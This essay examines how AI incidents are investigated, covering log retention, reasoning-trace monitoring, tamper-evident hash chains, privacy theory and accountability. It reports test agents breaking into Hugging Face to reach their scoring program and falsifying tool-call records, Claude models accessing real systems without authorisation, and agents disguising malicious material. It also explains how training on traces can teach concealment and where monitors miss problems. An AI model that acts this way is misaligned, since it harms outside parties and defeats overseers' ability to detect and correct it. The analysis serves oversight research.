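Only a few outsiders saw the underlying records. Two METR staff and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and they revised their report substantially. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the main model. OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited the report to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from what it flags in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

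Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it deliberately. Even complete logs are of limited use if only a model under investigation can read them fast enough.

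Some questions could only be answered with training records. METR has called for investigations that also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own investigation did not cover training. OpenAI examined the training history and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. This is plausible evidence of a cause, but the outside investigators did not examine the records behind it.

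### How long the records must last

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that the company had reported on 30 July. In these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator gave them internet access.

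Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 past runs. Casar (2026), a US congressman who wrote to ask the company for more information, notes that the earliest dated from April and went undetected for roughly three months, until a review that began on 23 July. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it doesn't say how large the sample was. If each incident occupied a single run and the company had checked a random 1% of runs, it would have had about a 3% chance of catching at least one incident.

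The review could cover the April incident only because Anthropic still had the transcripts in July. Its completeness is harder to judge because, as Casar complains, Anthropic did not fully explain which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or confirm that there had been no other incidents. Anthropic also did not say whether anyone had kept the test environments' network logs. Those logs could matter because they show what data actually left the machine, while a transcript shows what the model tried to do.

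In a similar case, an AI agent gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The access was discovered in August, and the government learned of it in September.

These delays suggest that a record helps only if it is kept until after the harm is discovered. The table compares the delays with two common retention periods. Thirty days is typical for customers' data, as the previous section showed. Six months is the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Neither period is aimed at developers' own tests, but harm done by an agent working for a customer could go unnoticed for just as long.

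| Event | Date | Discovery | Delay | 30-day log | Six-month log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI makes the connection on 20 July | 9 days | Survives | Survives |
| Agents' first message on OpenAI's internal service | 12 May | Same investigation, 20 July | 69 days | Gone | Survives |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June | August | 32 to 91 days | Gone | Survives |
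| Anthropic's earliest incident | April | Review begins on 23 July | 84 to 113 days | Gone | Survives |

Even if the Medicare access happened on the last day of June and was discovered on the first day of August, a 30-day log would have expired two days before the discovery. The Hugging Face attack is the only event in the table that such a log would have covered, and even that investigation would have needed the records for longer. Records from 8 July, when the agents set up the message board they used in the attack, would have expired on 7 August, but METR received its fuller set of transcripts on a visit that began on 15 August.

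A short retention period therefore needs a hold, which is an instruction to stop deleting records once someone suspects a problem. OpenAI did something like this on 5 July, when it took the compromised service offline and preserved its storage. But a hold cannot recover records that have already been deleted, and in a long campaign the records showing how it began are deleted first.

Six months is long enough for every event in the table, though not by a wide margin. Records from April would expire in October, and Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR at the end of August. Harm to people can take longer to emerge. If the booking assistant gave the patient with a lump in her neck a routine slot, and a doctor diagnosed cancer eight months later, a six-month rule would have allowed the log of that booking to be deleted. Anthropic's two-year period for flagged chats would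 help only if a filter had flagged this ordinary request for an appointment.

Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that developers extend if an investigation becomes necessary. They would also allow longer periods where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. This is more sensible than a single period, although it depends on someone correctly predicting which uses are riskier. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero data retention. They suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse by these customers, but such rules do little about mistakes made by an honest customer's agent.

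Keeping records also achieves nothing if nobody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The test resumed on 7 July after a partial repair, and the attack began four days later. OpenAI had the relevant records throughout, but its incident responders did not understand what the messages meant.

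### Reasoning traces as evidence

The agents' reasoning traces suggested that the attack, which looked like theft from the outside, had a narrower purpose. METR had its AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 had written about gaining access to the program that scored their test or to information about it. The labels are rough because the investigators had no time to check them closely.

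The traces also show that agents had recognised the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" ("HF infra" means Hugging Face's systems). A server log would have shown the intrusion, but not whether the agent recognised that it was out of bounds. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

What a trace leaves out is harder to interpret. METR found much written reasoning about deceiving automated checks, but very little about deceiving people. Yet some agents gave malicious material harmless-sounding descriptions, which seemed designed to escape notice. The AI analyst that summarised one such case did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. More generally, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Little evidence of deception in the traces could therefore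 mean that there was little deception, that agents didn't write it down, or that the reader missed it.

Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's models wrote out their plans to cheat before carrying them out. They also cite older work showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. A written plan followed by the matching action is therefore strong evidence that a model cheated deliberately, but a reasoning trace without a plan is weak evidence that it didn't.

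Anthropic's incidents show that an explicit trace can still be ambiguous. In one, according to the company's account, quoted by Casar, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning, but the models had been told that they had no internet access, so the mistake may have been partly genuine. At the end of August the company still did not know whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the environment was real. It is rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and examining their internal workings directly.

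Evidence from one model's traces may not carry over to the next. OpenAI reports that on 19 July a second unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, took unauthorised actions on the company's own systems. It says this model differed from Astra in its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That difference is a fair reason not to blame Astra for the other model's actions, and also not to assume that Astra's traces will reveal as much as those of the July models.

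### Why developers read traces but avoid training on them

In response to the incident, OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of reasoning traces and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for.

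If monitoring reveals a plan to cheat, training the model not to have such plans may instead teach it to hide them. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the developer deducts points whenever a trace contains a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the deduction either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. Both get the same score, so training may leave the cheating in place and remove the evidence. Ezell and colleagues report that the 2025 study found this effect when researchers applied strong pressure of this kind.

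For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on reasoning traces. This spring it discovered that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to do so. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software, and it added technical measures to make the mistake less likely. An investigator should therefore ask how a model was trained before relying on its traces.

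Developers can still act on what they read by stopping a run, going back to an earlier version of the model, or repairing the task that rewarded cheating. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them. These measures probably still create some pressure towards clean-looking traces, because a company that keeps only the models with such traces will gradually select for them. But the pressure is much weaker than when every trace affects a score.

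The July transcripts are weak evidence that avoiding training on reasoning makes agents less likely to disguise it. The agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their tool calls but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read both. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning, but it isn't sure.

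### Logs that reveal tampering

All these records lose much of their value if someone could have changed them afterwards. Help Net Security points out that whoever controls the machine storing an ordinary log can edit it without anyone noticing. The article's author has an interest in the matter because he or she is building a product to prevent such edits, but the basic technique for preventing them doesn't depend on any one product.

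The technique relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that produces it too. A tamper-evident log calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and h_0 is an agreed starting value.

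In a toy version, each entry has a code number and the starting fingerprint is h_0 = 0. Each new fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry's code and keeping the last two digits. Suppose someone at the clinic later changes the second entry from Thursday to Friday, which changes its code from 36 to 37.

| Entry | Code | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
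|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant reads the calendar | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 2. Assistant books Thursday at three | 36, later 37 | 97 | 98 |
| 3. Assistant emails a confirmation | 61 | 40 | 47 |

The third entry is unchanged, but its fingerprint no longer matches because the fingerprint also depends on all the earlier entries. With the toy function, someone could easily find an altered entry that has the same fingerprint, since there are only 100 possible fingerprints, compared with 2^256 for SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

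A person who controls the whole log could still change the second entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To detect this, someone else has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the clinic had sent the number 40 to its regulator that evening, the regulator could tell that a log now ending in 47 had been changed, without needing any patient's data. Help Net Security recommends signing each entry with a key the agent doesn't hold and storing the resulting receipts where the agent cannot reach them.

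If OpenAI had kept such a chain for the message board and stored copies of the fingerprints elsewhere, METR could have checked whether agents had edited old messages before 20 July. The chain would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, because those entries were already false when they entered the log and a chain only reveals later changes.

The fingerprints also cannot show that an event was never logged. Suppose the assistant cancelled the other patient's appointment between the first and second entries, and the logging software failed to record it. The fingerprints would still be 23, 97 and 40, and the log would pass every check. The investigator would have to find the cancellation in the calendar company's log, if the company had kept one.

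## What is lost when conversations with AI are observed?

An investigator who reads the logs of a clinic's AI assistant to find out why it cancelled one patient's appointment will probably also learn that another patient is afraid she has cancer. Fuller logs make accidents easier to explain, but they also reveal more about people who did nothing wrong. Several legal scholars and philosophers argue that observers should leave some activity in an opaque zone, an area of use that a given observer cannot see. They mostly wrote about governments, websites and shops, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to chatbots.

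### Freedom to think and read unwatched

Richards's *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) starts with freedom of thought and extends to private spaces, reading and confidential communication. His later article, *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), rests on two premises. The first is a value judgement that free citizens should be able to make up their own minds about ideas large and small, so they must be free to read and to consult people they trust. The second is a claim about behaviour, that people who think someone may be watching avoid ideas that others might find deviant. If both premises hold, surveillance of reading and thinking harms a free society. Richards includes surveillance by companies, partly because governments can buy or subpoena what companies collect.

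The argument extends to chatbots only if typing to one counts as thinking, reading or consulting. That seems right for a user who asks whether her religion is true, a question she might once have looked into at a library, but wrong for a user who tells an AI agent to pay an invoice.

Richards quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who argued in 2005 that a computer cannot invade privacy by sifting data, because it is not sentient, and that sifting in fact keeps most private data away from human readers. Developers could say the same of their classifiers, since no person reads most conversations. But whether users hold back depends on what they think might happen to their words, and a flagged conversation may be read by a person and stored for two years. Posner was also thinking of software that looked for names and phone numbers, whereas a classifier that scores what a message means does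 something closer to reading. He is still partly right, because a filter that looks for one narrow danger and discards everything else gives users less to fear than a curious employee does.

Secret monitoring is a harder case for Richards, because people who don't know they are being watched won't change their behaviour. He replies that large secret programmes eventually leak, and that the watcher gains power over the watched in the meantime. The second reply is a separate argument, since it doesn't depend on anyone feeling inhibited.

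William Simon, writing in *Boston Review*, objects that the pressure people feel when others can see them is often benign, and that Richards relies on a vague and sinister idea of power. Nothing would be lost if a user dropped a plan to defraud his employer because he thought somebody might read it. Richards can accept this, since he would allow the state to read private thoughts with a warrant. He is concerned with the many people who would drop harmless questions for the same reason.

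*Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a sympathetic reply to Richards, calls intellectual privacy "too narrow and politically fraught" as a basis for policy. It instead proposes limits on any technology capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance. This approach has a practical advantage for chatbots, because a rule that protected only intellectual conversations would require a person or software to examine every conversation to see which ones qualified.

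### Room to develop as a person

In *What Privacy Is For*, Cohen (2013) argues that people are formed by their relationships and culture, and gain some independence gradually, by experimenting, playing and running into things they did not expect. She rejects the assumption in much liberal writing on privacy that people already have their own views and only need shelter for them. In her account, privacy gives people "breathing room" to decide how close to let others come, while companies and governments try to make them fixed, transparent and predictable. On this view, surveillance can prevent people from developing independence as well as discourage them from using it.

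A sixteen-year-old might argue for communism with a chatbot in March and for monarchy in May. Suppose no employee reads either conversation, but the chatbot uses the March conversation when it answers her in May. It might keep steering her back towards opinions she was only trying out. This would be a harm under Cohen's argument, even though nobody was watching and the girl felt no fear. Deleting the March conversation would help her in a way that a ban on human review would not.

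If other people shape us completely, though, it is hard to explain why a company's influence is worse than a teacher's. Cohen acknowledges this difficulty in *Turning Privacy Inside Out* (2019), where she writes that privacy cannot effectively serve autonomy unless its defenders confront the fact that selves are constructed. Her 2013 article suggests that the outcome depends on what constrains people and how tightly. A teacher is one influence among many, while a chatbot that a teenager consults about everything could become a much tighter constraint. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much influence is too much.

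Memory can also help a user, since a chatbot that remembers an allergy gives safer advice about dinner. Someone who asks it to remember is deciding for herself what it should know about her. Cohen's argument therefore supports giving users control over old conversations better than it supports keeping no record at all.

### Information that stays in its setting

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a flow of information breaches privacy when it violates those norms. To judge a flow under this theory, which she calls contextual integrity, we need to know who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. It is appropriate for the patient's message about the lump in her neck to reach the clinic for her treatment,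 but it would breach her privacy if the message reached her employer.

Definitions of privacy as secrecy miss that people can share information with one audience without agreeing to share it with others. Cohen points out that people who tell friends or an airplane seatmate about their lives don't think they have also told their employers. A user can likewise tell a chatbot a secret without agreeing that anyone who can obtain the log may read it.

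Judging new practices by old norms could rule out a useful flow of information merely because it is unfamiliar. Nissenbaum therefore treats existing norms as a presumption, which a new flow can overcome by serving the purposes of the setting better. Patients go to a clinic to be treated safely, so sending the clinic's logs to a team that checks whether the assistant misses urgent symptoms would probably be acceptable, but using those logs to sell life insurance would not.

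A general-purpose chatbot creates a more serious problem because it has no single setting. In one evening a user may treat it as a doctor, a priest, a colleague and a search engine. If the norms follow the role, her medical questions deserve a doctor's confidentiality, but the company has never promised her that, and it would have to classify her messages to know when the duty applied. If the norms follow the company's terms of service, the theory does little to constrain the company, which can rewrite those terms. Contextual integrity therefore gives clearer answers about the clinic's assistant, because the clinic's setting had established norms before the software was introduced.

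### Power over people whose records nobody reads

The remaining argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American Republican Party. Republicans think a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices and she doesn't control that power. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave can live as he likes only while the master allows it.

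Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applies this idea to three people. One loses her privacy and suffers interference as a result. Another knows she has lost it, but nothing further happens. The third never finds out, and nothing further happens to her either. An argument based on inhibition can't explain what the third person has lost, but a republican can say that somebody has acquired power over her. A user whose conversation is stored unread on a company's server is in the same position.

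People who hold this kind of power sometimes use it. Richards recalls that the FBI acknowledged hiding microphones in Martin Luther King's hotel rooms on 16 occasions, looking for material to discredit him. He also notes that most former communist states in Eastern Europe strictly regulate access to old secret police files, mainly because people could use them to blackmail politicians. Those files outlasted the governments that made them, and a company's logs could similarly outlast its current management and privacy policy.

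The argument may make interference seem less important than it is. According to Novak (2021), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argue that playing down interference with people's preferences invites paternalism. A developer might read users' conversations "for their own good" and claim to dominate nobody. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) discusses another objection, from Niko Kolodny, who thinks the underlying wrong is subordination, or having an inferior standing, and that non-subordination should replace non-domination as the ideal. If Kolodny is right, an unread log is objectionable when it helps to place the user beneath the company, not merely because someone could misuse it.

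Objecting to every ability to misuse records is also impractical, because almost anyone who holds a record has that ability, including a clinic with an appointment book. Republicans can reply that what matters is who controls the ability. Suppose a woman gives a friend her car keys and tells him not to return them if she has been drinking. He can interfere with her evening, but only on terms she set and can change. A log that nobody can open without independent approval, under rules that users helped to make, is more like this arrangement than like a master's power over a slave.

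Telling users about the rules is not enough to achieve this. Hall, in *A Republican Critique of Transparency*, criticises the view that people should trust whoever watches them openly, even if they have no say in the rules. By this standard, a clear privacy policy helps but does not solve the problem. Anthropic developed its new safeguards with business customers, but the patients whose messages might pass through those customers' systems had no comparable part in the design.

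*Surveillance, freedom and the republic* argues that surveillance has outgrown the institutions republicans traditionally relied on to restrain power. It proposes a dedicated counter-power as well as stronger privacy. *Surveillance Capitalism or Information Republic?* (2022) looks for remedies to the domination that comes from corporate surveillance. But the same reasoning can justify observation. *Privacy in the republic* (2019) notes that republicans have traditionally been wary of privacy because people might use it to evade their civic responsibilities. If nobody can examine the booking assistant's decisions, the clinic has unchecked power over its patients.

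*Unity in Privacy Diversity* finds close family resemblances between rival accounts of privacy, including Cohen's and Nissenbaum's. These accounts can still lead to different conclusions about particular practices. The table applies the four arguments to the case of the patient who wrote about her neck.

| Practice | Free thought | Development | Setting | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy stays unread, and she knows | Objects if it makes her hold back | No clear objection | Accepts it if it resembles ordinary medical records | Objects unless someone independent controls access |
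| A copy stays unread, and she does not know | No objection until she finds out | No clear objection | Depends on who holds the copy | Objects more strongly |
| The assistant uses her old messages to shape its answers | No clear objection | Objects if she cannot stop it | Accepts it if it serves her care | Objects if she cannot stop it |
| The clinic passes her messages to her employer | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects |

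The case of the unread copy matters most in practice, because companies store far more conversations than they read. Only the domination argument applies to it regardless of what the patient knows, and that argument is more against the lack of control over the copy than against the copy itself.

### Evidence that people hold back

Richards's claim about behaviour is the easiest part of these arguments to test. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney used the disclosures as a natural experiment in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell sharply after the disclosures, by roughly 20 to 30%, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Groups of less sensitive articles showed no comparable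 change.

This is good evidence that some people stopped reading lawful material, but weaker evidence of how many did so out of fear. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger. Page views also don't show whether readers went elsewhere.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied searches, which are closer to what people type into a chatbot. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, they used Google's index of search volume for 282 terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate each term's sensitivity, including whether it might get a user into trouble with the US government. Searches for the terms that raters thought risky fell by a few per cent after June 2013. A later version of the paper, with more countries, found that health-related searches accounted for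 part of the decline. That is worrying for the patient with the lump, because someone who avoids a medical question can come to harm even if they have nothing to hide from the state.

Google was among the companies named in the disclosures, so some users may have avoided being watched by taking their risky searches to a competitor instead of giving them up. A chatbot user could similarly run an open-weight model at home, but would need suitable hardware and some technical skill.

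Both studies measured how people responded to a sudden, heavily reported revelation about a government, not to a developer's ordinary logging. A retention policy attracts much less attention, so its effect might be smaller. But a conversation reveals more than a search term, so people who do think about the log may have more reason to hold back. The continued popularity of chatbots doesn't settle how much users hold back, because logs don't record the questions they decide not to ask.

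The court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats made a closer test possible. According to an opinion essay published by Common Dreams, the order was issued on 13 May 2025 and did not cover Enterprise accounts, Edu accounts or software customers with zero data retention. Someone with counts of conversation topics could compare how often consumers and exempt users raised sensitive subjects before and after the order. If only consumers became more cautious, the order would be a likely cause. However, the two groups use chatbots for different purposes, and many consumers probably never heard of the order. It would be cleaner to randomly assign volunteers to two versions of the same chatbot with different, truthfully described retention periods and compare their questions.

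Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) examines how workers at a large mobile phone factory in China behaved when managers could see them. Researchers he placed among the workers found that employees knew faster methods but hid them when managers were near, partly to avoid having to explain them. Bernstein then used curtains to block managers' view of a few randomly chosen production lines. Output on those lines rose by about 10 to 15% over the following months.

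The workers could still see one another, and the factory still counted the phones they made. The experiment therefore suggests that an employer may do better by checking results than by watching every step. A clinic that gives its receptionists an AI assistant could check whether bookings are correct without reading every clumsy draft they ask it to improve. The clinic might learn less about individual receptionists, but they would be more likely to experiment with the tool.

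The experiment covered one factory with an easily counted product, so its result may not hold elsewhere. Rare harms also might not show up in any count of output. The experiment doesn't support hiding AI agents from view either. The factory's workers could not easily fake a finished phone, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly looking for ways to cheat the program that scored them.

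### Opacity for individuals, transparency for the powerful

*Privacy, Data Protection and Law Enforcement* (Gutwirth and De Hert, 2006) combines the case for privacy with the case for oversight by distinguishing two kinds of legal tool that limit power. Opacity tools bar the powerful from certain parts of a person's life, while transparency tools let them act but require them to follow rules and answer for what they do. The paper treats privacy mainly as an opacity tool and data-protection law mainly as a transparency tool.

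They use "opacity" to mean freedom from interference, not invisibility. Their example is the home, where people may do things that the law forbids in public, but which the police can still enter with a warrant under strict conditions. They expect lawmakers to use transparency tools by default. Lawmakers should adopt prohibitions only for the parts of life on which a person's autonomy depends, and only after weighing the actual risks.

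The pairing works well when a lone user faces a large developer, but less well when the user is a danger to someone else. Suppose a man spends several evenings asking a chatbot how to find where his former wife lives, and mentions that he has bought a gun. He has less power than the developer but more than she does, so an argument against domination has to support protecting her too.

The comparison with the home is only partly useful. Gutwirth and De Hert say that a home does not excuse the crimes committed in it, but police who want a search warrant usually need evidence from outside the house, such as a neighbour's report. When someone uses an AI system to commit a crime, the conversation may contain the only evidence. A developer that scans every conversation for such evidence is doing something like what police would do if they searched every house to find out where they had grounds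 for a warrant.

However, unlike a house, a chatbot takes part in the conversation. The man is asking the developer's system for help, and the system can refuse without storing his words or reporting him to anyone. A refusal also leaves him free to think what he likes. This makes live checks easier to justify than a searchable archive. But a refusal doesn't warn his former wife, and he may find the address another way. Whether the developer should do more depends on how often such warnings are right and what happens when they are wrong, which the comparison cannot show.

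Gutwirth and De Hert describe a Dutch law that prohibited employers from using hidden cameras to detect fraud. A shopkeeper who suspected an employee of theft had to ask the police to do the filming. The law still allowed secret surveillance, but not by a private party with power over the suspect. A developer could likewise pass on a well-founded suspicion without investigating its user in secret. But the shopkeeper already has a reason to suspect someone, and the law does not cover how widely a company may look for suspects in the first place.

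A small firm complicates the pairing in another way. A letting agency with two staff might use an AI agent that answers enquiries about flats and turns away applicants with foreign-sounding names. The owner is less powerful than the developer but more powerful than the applicants. Each applicant sees one polite refusal, so only the agency's logs could reveal the pattern. But those logs may also include letters about the owner's divorce, which she drafted with the same assistant.

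The letters belong in an opaque zone, but the refusals don't, because they affected other people. The instruction that caused the refusals is harder to classify. If the owner told the agent to avoid tenants who "would be trouble", that phrase expresses her private opinion and also explains the harm. An investigator needs to see it, and her claim to privacy became much weaker when she told a machine to act on it. Her claim would still be strong if she had only complained to the chatbot about difficult tenants, with no effect on any application. It would help if the agency's software stored instructions to the agent separately from other conversations, so that the investigator could read the instructions without opening the rest.

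Critics also question the distinction. A text published by FIDIS argues that privacy rights should not be set against data protection, because both exist to protect privacy. This seems right about the purpose of the law, but the two tools still do different things, and a developer can satisfy one while ignoring the other. For example, it might fully document who may read the owner's divorce letters without asking whether it should keep them. Hall's criticism is more damaging, because if openness still leaves people dominated when they have no say in the rules, a developer could publish every detail of its monitoring without making its power acceptable.

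### Whose opacity deserves protection?

These arguments give individuals the strongest claim to privacy. Only people form beliefs and develop a self, and someone alone at a keyboard has little power over anyone else. The claim weakens as a conversation turns into action, especially when an AI agent carries it out.

Professions that have a duty of secrecy make a different claim, on behalf of their clients. Richards notes that the law has long imposed such duties on lawyers, doctors, trustees and librarians, and he suggests similar obligations for companies that hold records of what people read and think. The reason is practical as well as moral, because a patient who expects her doctor to talk may not mention the symptom that matters. (Legal privilege, which can keep a lawyer's communications out of court, has its own rules.)

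The secrecy protects the client, so a professional can't fairly use it against her. The clinic has a good reason to keep the patient's messages from a cloud company's reviewers, but not to withhold from her the instructions that led the assistant to give her a routine slot. The same log may contain both, so a clinic that wants to hide its mistake can cite the privacy of the messages as a reason to withhold the log.

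An organisation doesn't form beliefs or grow up as a person does, so its claim to privacy rests mostly on the interests of its customers and staff. Customers may have confided in it, and staff, like Bernstein's factory workers, may do better without a manager watching each step. An organisation also has trade secrets, but these have commercial value and little to do with freedom of thought. European human rights law partly reflects this difference between people and organisations. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), a case about the search of a lawyer's office, the European Court of Human Rights extended the protection of private life and the home to some business premises. But it added that the state's power to interfere might well be wider there, as Gutwirth and De Hert report.

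Commercial terms for AI often do the opposite, reserving zero data retention for businesses. The Common Dreams essay criticizes the preservation order for covering ordinary users while sparing customers who could afford safer arrangements. This is partly unfair, because a hospital that buys zero retention also protects its patients, but their protection then depends on where they type. If the patient asks about her lump through a clinic's AI tool covered by such a contract, the developer may store nothing, but if she asks the same question from her own ChatGPT account that evening, OpenAI will by default keep it until she deletes it.

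## How can opacity protect conduct from accountability?

Deleting a patient's messages stops curious staff from reading them, but it can also remove evidence she would need for a complaint against the clinic. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

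If the patient with the lump in her neck complains to the health regulator and the clinic has kept no log, the regulator can't check the clinic's account of what happened. It might clear a clinic that was at fault, or penalise one whose assistant behaved correctly. An honest clinic therefore has its own reason to keep a log.

Opaque conduct often escapes accountability because nobody knows to ask about it. The applicants whom the letting agency's AI agent rejected because of their names don't know they have grounds to complain, so a regulator with all the legal powers it needs might never open a case.

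Bovens separates accountability from transparency because a company can publish a document without having to answer questions about it. A body seeking answers can also receive some information but be unable to get the rest. After Anthropic replied to questions about its models' break-ins during tests, Rep. Casar's office listed the questions the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone had warned it of the danger and how close one model came to succeeding when it tried to obtain funds. Casar could publicise the gaps, but a single member of Congress cannot compel a company to answer.

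### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep some information secret on purpose. Most people lack the training to read code. And some systems are hard to interpret even for experts with full access, because they combine many learned values in ways that don't resemble human reasoning. In her spam filter example, an expert can list the weight the filter gives to each word and still not have the kind of explanation a person would give for calling an email spam.

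Burrell wrote about how an algorithm reaches a decision, but accountability also concerns what people did with the algorithm. Her categories of opacity are still useful because each calls for a different remedy.

| Case | Main source of opacity | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A company won't reveal how its risk score works | Secrecy | Inspection by someone bound to confidentiality |
| The patient gets the assistant's full log but can't interpret the tool calls | Lack of expertise | An expert acting for her |
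| METR's investigators receive transcripts millions of tokens long | Complexity | Reading tools that don't depend on the model under investigation |
| A company's filter stops recording what it catches, and nobody notices | None of the three | Regular tests that the recording works |

A complex monitoring system can miss misconduct even when the company wants to find it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude. One automated monitor checks all of the model's output from the most common agent software. A second monitor, which also reads the prompts, covers 25% of the potentially consequential actions from common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other requests that involve tools. A further filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, though in two cases it also discarded most of the real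 problems. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. Repeated misconduct should still surface eventually if the filter discards real problems at random, but any kind of misconduct it consistently discards could continue indefinitely.

The last row of the table fits Burrell's scheme badly because the record did not exist. Nobody had hidden it, and nobody would have struggled to understand it. Anthropic disclosed such a case in August 2026.

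### Eleven months without filters or flags

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the dangers its models pose under the Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The second is the August *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report's most serious disclosure concerns contractors whom outside vendors hired to talk to Claude and rate its answers. Developers use this kind of feedback to train their models.

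In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block answers that might help someone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers.

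Anthropic left the vendors to vet these people. It now says that many vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", its term for people with limited resources who might seek known chemical or biological weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming role (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) would have given them what they needed.

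The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording flags or passing them to reviewers. The reviewers had no reason to suspect a problem, because an empty list of flags looks the same whether nobody is misusing the model or recording is off. A company can guard against this by regularly sending a harmless test message, one that should trigger the filter, through every route into the model and treating a missing flag as a fault.

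Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the raw transcripts. It ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people sent during the affected period and told it to flag harmful biological content. These flags replaced the missing ones, though a later model with new instructions will not have flagged exactly what the original classifiers would have. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

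| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations with both legitimate and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers, because Anthropic itself says that a red-teaming job would have been a good cover. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from somebody with a real plan, a random sample of 30 had only about an 8% chance of including it. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job compared with the whole review.

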